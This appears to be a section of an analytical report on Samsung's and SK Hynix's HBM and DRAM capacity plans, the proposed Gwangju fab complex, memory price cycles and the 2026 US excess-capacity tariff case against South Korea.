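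### The next generation, and shorter stacks

Samsung sent out HBM4E samples in May 2026 and plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027, with larger volumes in the second half. According to a 7 October headline listed in HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), the memory had passed Nvidia's qualification tests. On its results call three weeks later, Samsung said only that customer feedback was positive, so it is safer to treat the tests as unfinished.

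In August, Nvidia also reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to supply more HBM4 in eight-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones, to give it more flexibility on heat, packaging yields and scarce memory (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). Both companies reportedly aim to begin volume shipments of the eight-layer version in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

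If each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, a working eight-layer stack uses 8.7 chips on average, including those lost in failed stacks, compared with 13.5 for a 12-layer one. The same wafers would make about 56% more stacks, so Nvidia could build more GPUs, each with less memory. Higher-capacity chips can recover much of the lost memory. Eight 4-gigabyte HBM4E chips would hold 32 gigabytes, close to the 36 held by twelve 3-gigabyte HBM4 chips.

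SK Hynix presented this change as proof that demand exceeds supply, and said customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could provide. That is plausible, but customers often ask for more than they need when they expect rationing. The change could also weaken the advantage of whichever company is better at tall stacks, since eight layers are easier to bond than 12.

### Contracts for future capacity

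Both companies now sell memory under long-term supply contracts that cover ordinary DRAM and other products as well as HBM.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed by October 2026 | 14 customers | 10 large customers, with 10 more in talks |
| Length | Usually five years | Several years |
| Volume | More than half of total capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 |
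| Price | Follows the market within an agreed range | Terms not published |
| Security | Deposits and other safeguards | Terms not published |
| Sold out | DRAM and HBM "effectively" through 2029 | HBM for 2027 |

SK Hynix claims to be sold out through 2029, counting both signed contracts and demand that it is still discussing with customers. It plans to keep a similar share of its capacity under contract in the longer term and use the rest flexibly, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. Almost half of its capacity may therefore depend only on purchase plans that customers can change.

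The deposits improve on older agreements because a customer that cancels could lose money. SK Hynix hasn't disclosed how large they are. If they are small compared with the value of the memory, a customer might still cancel in a severe slump and lose the deposit. The price range also limits the gains for both sides. TrendForce estimates that contract price caps now cover about half of all DRAM purchases (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

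These contracts don't yet give either company a reason to start building at Gwangju. SK Hynix has published a contracted share only for 2027 and 2028, before the complex opens. Samsung has a target for 2030, the year the government wants the first Gwangju chips, but could meet it from Pyeongtaek and Yongin. Neither company has announced a contract that names Gwangju.

Five-year contracts signed now will run into 2031, and some customers want extensions. Samsung has received more extension requests than it expected and has little spare capacity to promise. SK Hynix made its spending in South Korea's southwest partly conditional on long-term contracts, so a large prepaid order for 2031 or later would be strong evidence that it intends to build there.

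### Which plants can affect which HBM generation

HBM4E should enter mass production in the first half of 2027. Neither company has given a launch date for HBM5. Recent generations have arrived one to two years apart, which suggests 2028 or 2029 for HBM5 and 2030 or 2031 for its successor. The table uses those guesses. Customers usually want to test memory from a new fab even if they have already approved the design, so a new plant starts to affect orders some months after it opens.

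| Plant | Expected output | HBM generations it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026 | HBM4 and HBM4E |
| SK Hynix Y1, Yongin, with packaging at P&T7 | Late 2027 | Later HBM4E, then HBM5 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Early 2028 | Later HBM4E, then HBM5 |
| Samsung Line 5, Onyang (packaging) | From June 2028 | HBM5 |
| Samsung P5-2, Pyeongtaek | 2029 | HBM5 |
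| SK Hynix Y2 and Samsung's first Yongin fab | Around 2030 | Later HBM5 and its successor |
| Gwangju | June 2030 target; 2031 more likely | HBM5's successor |

M15X is the only new wafer fab on this list that can affect the competition for orders in 2027. It gives SK Hynix more HBM4 just as its yields improve. Samsung has to increase its HBM output that year at existing fabs, mostly by using wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM. Samsung can do this more easily than SK Hynix because it has more DRAM capacity, which is probably a large part of why forecasters expect it to take the lead.

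The new fabs matter more from 2028, because a qualified supplier gains share by opening a cleanroom when customers want more HBM than either company can make. SK Hynix's Y1 and Samsung's P5 should reach volume production within a few months of each other, so neither company has a clear lead on timing. Samsung's Line 5 opens later than SK Hynix's P&T7, so Samsung will depend more on its older packaging plants in early 2028.

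The new fabs will also have to make up for the output lost as memory chips become larger and more complex. Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 chips to be larger than their predecessors and to need many more layers of metal wiring, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026). Fewer of these chips will fit on each wafer, and each wafer will take longer to process. A company that added no wafer capacity would probably lose HBM share even if it passed every test on time.

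A Gwangju fab could eventually make much more memory than one product needs. Producing 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month takes roughly 20,000 wafers, while one estimate puts P5-2's capacity at 200,000 to 300,000. A fab of that size making only HBM could supply at least ten times the present Rubin output. Larger future chips would reduce that multiple, and the fab's owner would almost certainly make other DRAM there too.

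Samsung or SK Hynix will have to win many of the orders for Gwangju's HBM before the fab opens. Samsung and Nvidia were already discussing HBM5 in mid-2026. If its successor follows a similar schedule, customers will choose suppliers around 2028 or 2029, while builders are still working at the air base. A company could qualify the memory at an older fab first and move production to Gwangju later, which would reduce the risk from a construction delay.

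### What each company wants at Gwangju

SK Hynix was slower than Samsung to choose the southwest. Three days before the June announcement, Samsung was reportedly close to choosing Gwangju, while SK Hynix was still comparing a site in South Jeolla with places abroad (Wang, 2026, *Samsung eyes Gwangju chip site*). On 30 June, President Lee said that both companies' chairmen had promised to develop the southwest at the same time as Yongin (박).

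Since then SK Hynix has asked mainly for land. On 29 July one president and seven vice-presidents from the company visited the air base, according to a report on regional government records. On 1 September the mayor, Min Hyung-bae, went to Icheon to talk to chief executive Kwak No-jeong about the location of the fabs and long-term cooperation.

Samsung executives also inspected the base in July, but the company has mostly talked about speed, as Kim Yong-kwan did in August. City officials visited Pyeongtaek to see what a large Samsung complex needs.

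These requests fit the companies' positions in the competition over HBM. SK Hynix has less DRAM capacity than Samsung and plans to build all four of its Yongin fabs by 2033, so it will need another site to keep up. Samsung still has six fabs to build at Yongin and can gain more by getting its sites ready sooner. Yet Samsung is reportedly due to get the larger plot at Gwangju.

SK Hynix risks little by asking for land, since reserving a plot doesn't oblige it to build, and Samsung's request for speed doesn't commit it to a construction date. But each company has a reason to keep its place at Gwangju as long as the other does, because a rival with a finished fab during a shortage could take customers under contracts lasting five years or more.

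## Deciding how much to build: shortage, glut and US tariffs

Samsung and SK Hynix probably won't have to decide on a first Gwangju fab until early 2028, and it would sell its first chips in 2030 at the earliest. Memory is very scarce now, but that is weak evidence that it will be scarce in 2030, because the market has previously gone from boom to glut in about two years. The US government already counts the Gwangju complex as excess capacity. Its proposed tariff exempts chips, so US pressure on the companies to build in America matters more to Gwangju.

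### Why memory swings between shortage and glut

SK Hynix expects its first Yongin fab to take 31 to 34 months from groundbreaking to volume production. DRAM prices can double or halve in less than a year, so a company that orders a fab because prices are high cannot know what the fab's chips will sell for.

Once a fab is open, its owner has little reason to run it slowly. The owner has already spent most of the money on the building and machines, and another wafer brings in cash as long as its chips sell for more than the materials, power and labour used to make them. So output keeps growing for a while after prices start to fall.

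Buyers are slow to absorb the surplus because a phone or server design needs a more or less fixed amount of memory, so even a small surplus can push prices down sharply. As an illustration, if a 1% price cut led customers to buy only 0.2% more, the price would have to fall by almost 40% to sell a supply 10% above demand.

Companies can also cause a glut when each makes a sensible decision. If the world is short of 200,000 wafers a month, one large fab would fill the gap. If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each build one, they add 600,000. None of them wants to hold back, since the others would take its customers. Customers make the shortage look larger than it is by ordering the same memory from several suppliers, then cancelling some of the orders.

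The last full cycle began with the pandemic, when people bought computers to work and study at home. According to TrendForce, PC makers paid a contract price of $4.10 for a standard eight-gigabit DDR4 chip in the summer of 2021. Demand for PCs and phones then dropped while the fabs kept running, and by September 2023 the price had fallen 68% to $1.30. SK Hynix made a net loss of 9.1 trillion won that year, and Samsung's chip division made an operating loss of nearly 15 trillion won. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its financial year to August 2023.

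The companies responded by cutting back, which contributed to the present shortage. SK Hynix more than halved its capital spending in 2023, and Samsung stopped work on P5 in early 2024. Without that pause, P5 might have been producing memory by now.

### How scarce memory is in late 2026

A DDR4 chip that cost $1.30 in September 2023 cost $11.50 in January 2026. DDR4 prices rose unusually sharply because the big makers were phasing it out, but prices for other DRAM followed. Based on Counterpoint's figures for revenue and bits shipped, the average price per bit of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 was about four and a half times that of a year earlier, though changes in the product mix affect that average.

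South Korea's chip exports were worth $44.8 billion in June 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to ifeng, which reported that the trade ministry credited strong demand and higher memory prices. By August, Samsung and SK Hynix's combined operating profit was approaching 200 trillion won a quarter, according to Segye Ilbo.

Profits this high would cushion a fall in prices. SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. If its prices fell by 68%, as DDR4 prices did between 2021 and 2023, and its costs and volumes stayed the same, it would still have an operating margin of more than a third. But new cleanrooms will add to its costs, because the company has to charge their depreciation against profit whether or not it sells the chips.

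Investors are already worried about the next glut. In July, after Samsung brought forward production at Yongin, Edaily cited a *Barron's* analysis that fears of falling prices were hurting memory shares. The shares fell sharply again in October. *삼성·SK하이닉스 주가 폭락…中 반도체 추격에 '2029년 공급 과잉' 경고까지* (고, 2026) attributed the fall to concern that Chinese chipmakers were catching up and reported a forecast of oversupply in 2029.

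### What the forecasts assume about AI

Forecasters disagree mainly about how long AI companies will keep raising their spending. The last column of the table gives the condition each forecast depends on, whether or not the forecaster stated it. The US Trade Representative's report cites the forecast of a price peak, according to *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* (Faisal, 2026).

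| Forecast from | Period | Forecast | What AI spending has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK chairman Chey Tae-won | 2027 | Supply barely grows; demand rises at least 50–60% | Keep rising steeply for another year |
| TrendForce | 2027 | Memory takes 68% of big cloud companies' capital spending, up from 47% | Rise by about two-thirds, unless cloud companies cut other purchases |
| Forecasts cited by the US government | 2027 | Memory prices peak | Grow more slowly than supply after 2027 |
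| Samsung | Into 2028 | Shortage continues | Keep growing while the first new fabs open |
| Micron, in December 2025 | 2028 | HBM sales reach $100 billion, from $35 billion in 2025 | Support growth in HBM sales of about 40% a year |
| SK Hynix | Through 2029 | DRAM and HBM "effectively" sold out | Stay high enough for customers to keep to their plans |
| Forecast reported by 고 | 2029 | Oversupply | Fall behind the capacity added from 2027 |

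TrendForce's forecast is the most demanding. If cloud companies devote that much more of their budgets to memory without cutting other spending, their total budgets would have to rise by about 66% in one year. They might manage that, but they are more likely to buy less memory than they want or delay other equipment. Either would eventually reduce the pressure on prices.

The memory makers base their forecasts on customers' purchase plans, which outsiders can't see. But customers can change many of those plans, and the memory makers gain when customers expect a shortage. SK Hynix could be sold out in 2029 and still face falling prices, because its contract prices move with the market.

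Some people expect a glut despite the contracts. In October, a Herald Business column discussed an American think tank's warning of one. The column opened with hearsay that SK had been asking a lawmaker's office whether it could slow down or withdraw from a project, presumably the southwestern plan. This hearsay deserves little weight given Chey's visit to the air base the same month, although it would be sensible for a company to ask.

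None of the forecasts in the table reaches 2030, when the first Gwangju fab is supposed to open, but a rough calculation shows how fast demand would have to grow to absorb what Korea plans to build. The Business Times' *South Korea unveils ambitious tech plan* (2026) describes the government's target as doubling DRAM capacity in five years. Suppose Korea doubles its DRAM wafers and each wafer yields 10% more bits every year. If all the new wafers went into ordinary DRAM, Korean output would reach 3.2 times today's level, and sales would have to grow by 26% a year. If they all went into HBM, which takes about three times as many wafers per bit, sales would have to grow by about 17% a year.

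Before the AI boom, memory makers usually planned for DRAM demand to grow 15% to 20% a year. Growth at that rate might just absorb a doubling of capacity if the added capacity made HBM, but not if it made ordinary memory. The Korean plan therefore depends on AI companies continuing to buy a lot of HBM into the 2030s, even if demand stops growing as fast as expected for 2027.

### Micron and CXMT are expanding too

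Micron is adding capacity at about the same time as the Korean companies. In December 2025 it told investors that its first new fab in Idaho would produce wafers in mid-2027, that a second would be operating by the end of 2028, and that its first fab in New York State would supply memory from 2030. A month later it agreed in principle to buy an existing fab at Tongluo in Taiwan for $1.8 billion, to get a cleanroom without waiting for construction. The table compares these dates with the Korean ones.

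| First DRAM output | Samsung and SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 to early 2028 | Y1 at Yongin; P5 at Pyeongtaek | First Idaho fab; Tongluo |
| Late 2028 to 2029 | P5-2 at Pyeongtaek | Second Idaho fab |
| Around 2030 | Y2 and Samsung's first fab at Yongin | First New York fab |
| June 2030 target; 2031 more likely | Gwangju | None announced for this period |

Four plants are due to start within about nine months of each other. Companies fill cleanrooms in stages, so the plants won't cause a glut immediately. But by 2029 all four could be fairly full, with more fabs starting after them. That makes the forecast of oversupply in 2029 plausible even if AI spending levels off rather than falls.

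Gwangju is last in the building schedule. If prices fall in 2029, Samsung and SK Hynix can respond most cheaply by delaying fabs they have barely started. Construction at Gwangju is supposed to be well under way by then, but its machines will still be on order or not yet ordered.

China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, is harder to predict. Industry estimates from 2025 put its capacity at 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, less than half of Samsung's. In December 2025 it applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) through a listing in Shanghai. With state backing, it can expand during a slump, when a private company would stop. Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said in August that China's progress in chips gave him goosebumps.

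US export controls deny CXMT the most advanced chipmaking tools, including extreme ultraviolet scanners. The American and Chinese presidents left the controls on chipmaking equipment unresolved at their September summit, according to 이데일리's *미중 회담서 빠진 반도체 합의…K메모리 '안도 반 긴장 반'* (2026). While the controls last, CXMT will probably add mostly ordinary DRAM. That could still hurt the Korean companies' HBM business, because they would move more wafers to HBM if ordinary DRAM became cheap.

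### The American case against the Gwangju complex

On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled that policies in 14 economies had created excess manufacturing capacity and burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). The 194-page report on Korea cites the Gwangju complex as an example and, Nam reported, accuses the country of "expanding its manufacturing capacity untethered to market conditions".

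According to 정, Korea aims to export $200 billion of chips a year by 2030 and supports the industry with tax breaks, power and water. The government also promises faster permits in the southwest. The report credits this support for the two Korean companies' market shares, and warns that state-backed Chinese memory makers will make any glut worse. Greer told the American broadcaster CNBC that such plans were "not responding to actual demand" (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*).

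Washington is mainly predicting a future glut, so Korea can't refute the prediction just by pointing to the present shortage. *美 "삼성·SK하이닉스 D램 지배력, 정부 지원 결과"…호남 반도체 증설 정조준* (이, 2026) describes the US report as a warning about possible oversupply.

But the report offers little evidence for the prediction. USTR (2026) treated large or persistent trade surpluses, or idle capacity, as signs of excess in the notice that opened the case in March. Korea's goods surplus with the US almost doubled, from $28.5 billion in 2021 to $55.2 billion in 2025, according to 정 (2026), in *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*. But that figure covers all goods, including cars, and a country can run a surplus in chips because customers are short of them. The report's best Korean example of idle capacity is petrochemicals, where some plants run at only 60–70% of capacity, according to 박, 권 and 황, whereas memory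 fabs have too little capacity to meet demand.

The export target is also weak evidence. At June's pace, Korea would export $200 billion of chips in less than five months. Its exports have far exceeded the 2030 target, mostly because prices rose, with hardly any new fabs.

The report also warns that concentrating memory production in Korea could create a bottleneck in American supply chains. This is a reasonable worry, since two companies make most of the world's DRAM and nearly all their fabs are in Korea and China. But having too few suppliers is a separate problem from having too little memory, and a buyer can face both at once. More fabs at Gwangju would ease the shortage but increase the dependence on Korea.

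Right after that warning, the summary refers to the excess capacity of "Thailand". 김 (2026) found the same sentence in the Thai report, where it follows a passage about hard disk drives (*한국 반도체 지적하다 돌연 ‘태국’ 등장... 美 USTR 무역보고서 복붙했나*). The slip suggests that officials wrote a general case against 14 economies and then fitted memory chips into it, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How Korea replied

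Korea's industry ministry rejected much of the evidence. It said companies make investment decisions based on demand, while the state provides infrastructure and strengthens their core capabilities. In written comments in April, the ministry had already denied that Korea has structural excess capacity, according to The Korea Times (2026). It isn't considering major changes to its industrial policy.

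President Lee disputed the accusation on 29 November. "Isn't the problem that there's currently too little production", he asked reporters, and suggested that Washington knew this and needed a justification for its policy. *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (Yi, 2026) reports his argument that industrial competition is now between nations, and that companies depend on their governments for capital and infrastructure.

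The ministry told Washington that companies lead and the state supports them, but Lee said that the government now has a bigger role than individual firms, and he gave the southwestern fabs as an example. Two months earlier he had told investors in New York that Korea would double its chip capacity within five years, according to The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to double chip output in 5 yrs* (2026). American officials could readily use both statements to challenge the ministry's claim.

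People in the chip industry called the accusation badly timed. One told 박, 권 and 황 that memory makers have to expand because supply is short, and that the US also supports chip investment in Texas and Arizona. Segye Ilbo reported similar criticism of an American double standard. The facts support that criticism, since Washington has awarded Micron more than $6 billion in grants for new fabs and offers a 35% tax credit on chip plants, compared with Korea's 20% on equipment.

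### Does the evidence settle the argument?

Neither government can show what memory demand will be in 2030. Today's shortage is a good reason for Samsung and SK Hynix to fill P5 and Y1 quickly, but a poor reason to build a fab at Gwangju, because four or five other DRAM fabs should open before one there. If the companies wait until early 2028 to approve a Gwangju fab, they will know whether cloud companies kept raising their budgets in 2027 and how the market responded to the first new wafers.

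Public support doesn't prove that the fabs are unnecessary either. Every fab needs power and water, and the companies are paying for most of the first power line. But a tax credit makes a fab cheaper, so at the margin it encourages a company to build more or sooner. The American report's case would be stronger if it estimated how much of the planned capacity would not be built without the support.

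Washington's phrase "untethered to market conditions" fits the South Korean government's timetable better than the companies' plans. The government set the June 2030 target, while both companies have left themselves room to follow the market. The description would become accurate if the government pushed the companies to install machines during a slump, but so far it has only pushed them to choose a site.

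### The tariff, and why it exempts chips

The US proposes a tariff of up to 15% on Korean goods. That ceiling includes ordinary customs duties and an existing 12.5% tariff over forced labour, so the proposal would add at most 2.5 percentage points to goods already subject to the forced-labour tariff, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). The rate could rise to 25% if talks don't satisfy Washington or Korea doesn't keep its promises, which include $350 billion of investment in the US. Officials will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and hold a hearing on 25 January before the tariff can take effect.

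Chips are exempt because the US already covers them under Section 232, a separate law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that the official notice also exempts cars, steel and several other products covered by that law. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore won't pay this tariff on memory, even though Washington uses their fabs to justify it. Other Korean exporters, including some petrochemical companies, will pay it.

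The proposed tariff rate depends little on how much excess capacity Washington found. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) reported that Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and the EU get the same 15% ceiling, which matches their existing trade deals. The Trump administration needed new legal grounds for tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down its earlier country-by-country tariffs in February. Cancelling the Gwangju fabs would therefore probably not get Korea a lower rate. Kim Jung-kwan said that keeping 15% would be "more than a good result".

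The tariff may not do much about overcapacity elsewhere either. Gundermann (2026) argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve global overcapacity, in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Korean officials and companies met on 1 December to prepare a joint response, according to The Korea Herald's *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026).

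Section 232 tariffs are the greater danger to the chipmakers because the president can change them without waiting for the January hearing. After a ground-breaking ceremony for TSMC's Arizona expansion in early December, President Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, Lee reported. He had also talked about a 300% tariff on chips in August 2025, but the one he imposed five months later was 25% and covered only a narrow group of advanced processors.

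A very high tariff on memory would also hurt American companies, which would pay much of the cost because they can't replace Korean memory during a shortage. HBM would be hard to tax directly, since most of it goes from Korea to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with processors, and reaches the US inside finished accelerators or servers. The US government would have to tax the equipment that American AI companies are trying to buy. The harm to these buyers is the best reason to expect any tariff on memory to be much lower than 300%, or to exempt companies that promise to build in America.

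### Plants in America and China

Korean commentators mostly read the November report as pressure to build memory fabs in the United States. Edaily took this view the day after the report came out, noting that Samsung and SK Hynix are concentrating their production in Korea and China. Neither company is building a memory fab in America. Their American projects make other products or do other work, so they compete with Gwangju only to a limited extent.

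| Plant | Product | Cost | Status | Competes with Gwangju? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging and research | $4 billion | Under construction since August 2026; output from the second half of 2029 | Hardly; it needs DRAM wafers from Korea |
| Solidigm, Marcy, New York | NAND, two fabs | About $45 billion | Cancelled | Would have competed for money |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Processors for other companies | About $37 billion for its Texas projects | Under construction | For money, but not for memory orders |

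The Indiana plant is the only one of these that will handle HBM. SK Hynix makes no DRAM in the US, so it will have to ship wafers from Korea to Indiana, which adds to demand for Korean fabs. The plant takes very little money from those fabs, since its cost is about 1.3% of the 400 trillion won SK Hynix has promised for Gwangju. It might take some packaging work that SK Hynix would otherwise do in Cheongju.

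Solidigm's New York project was much larger. It would have cost about 59 trillion won, more than the roughly 40 trillion needed to open a first cleanroom at Gwangju. SK Hynix had hoped to help pay for it with revenue from an expanded NAND plant in Dalian, China, but that expansion needed more American-made equipment, and Washington hasn't granted the export licences. Solidigm then dropped the New York fabs.

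Washington thus helped stop an investment of the kind it now demands. It wants more chips made in America and fewer advanced chips made in China, but the Chinese plant was supposed to help finance the American plants. An industry official told Lee that the two goals were putting Korean chipmakers under pressure from both sides. The cancellation frees some money for Gwangju, but it also leaves SK Hynix with only a packaging plant to show Trump, who may not count it as American chip production.

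Samsung is in a better position because it already has fabs in Texas. It is building one in Taylor to make processors designed by other companies, including Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025. The US government awarded the Texas projects up to $4.7 billion in 2024. Samsung will probably have spent much of its own share of the Texas investment before a Gwangju fab needs machines. Splitting experienced engineers between Texas and Gwangju will be harder than splitting money, because Samsung will also need them at Pyeongtaek and Yongin.

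An American DRAM fab would compete directly with Gwangju for SK Hynix's money and customers. If it cost as much as an average SK Hynix fab at Yongin, about 150 trillion won, it would take the equivalent of more than a third of what the company has promised for the southwest, and American construction costs are higher. Lee Jong-hwan, a chip engineering professor at Sangmyung University, advises Korea to go ahead with its domestic plans and stay flexible about adding lines in the US. SK Hynix could afford both at 2026 prices, but in a slump it would have to choose between them.

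Neither company has to choose yet, and one industry official told Nam that US pressure was no reason to pause necessary investments. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, so he will still be in office if a board votes on the first Gwangju fab in early 2028. Approving it without offering Washington something would be risky. The cheapest offer would be to package more chips in America, which would still require wafers from Korea.
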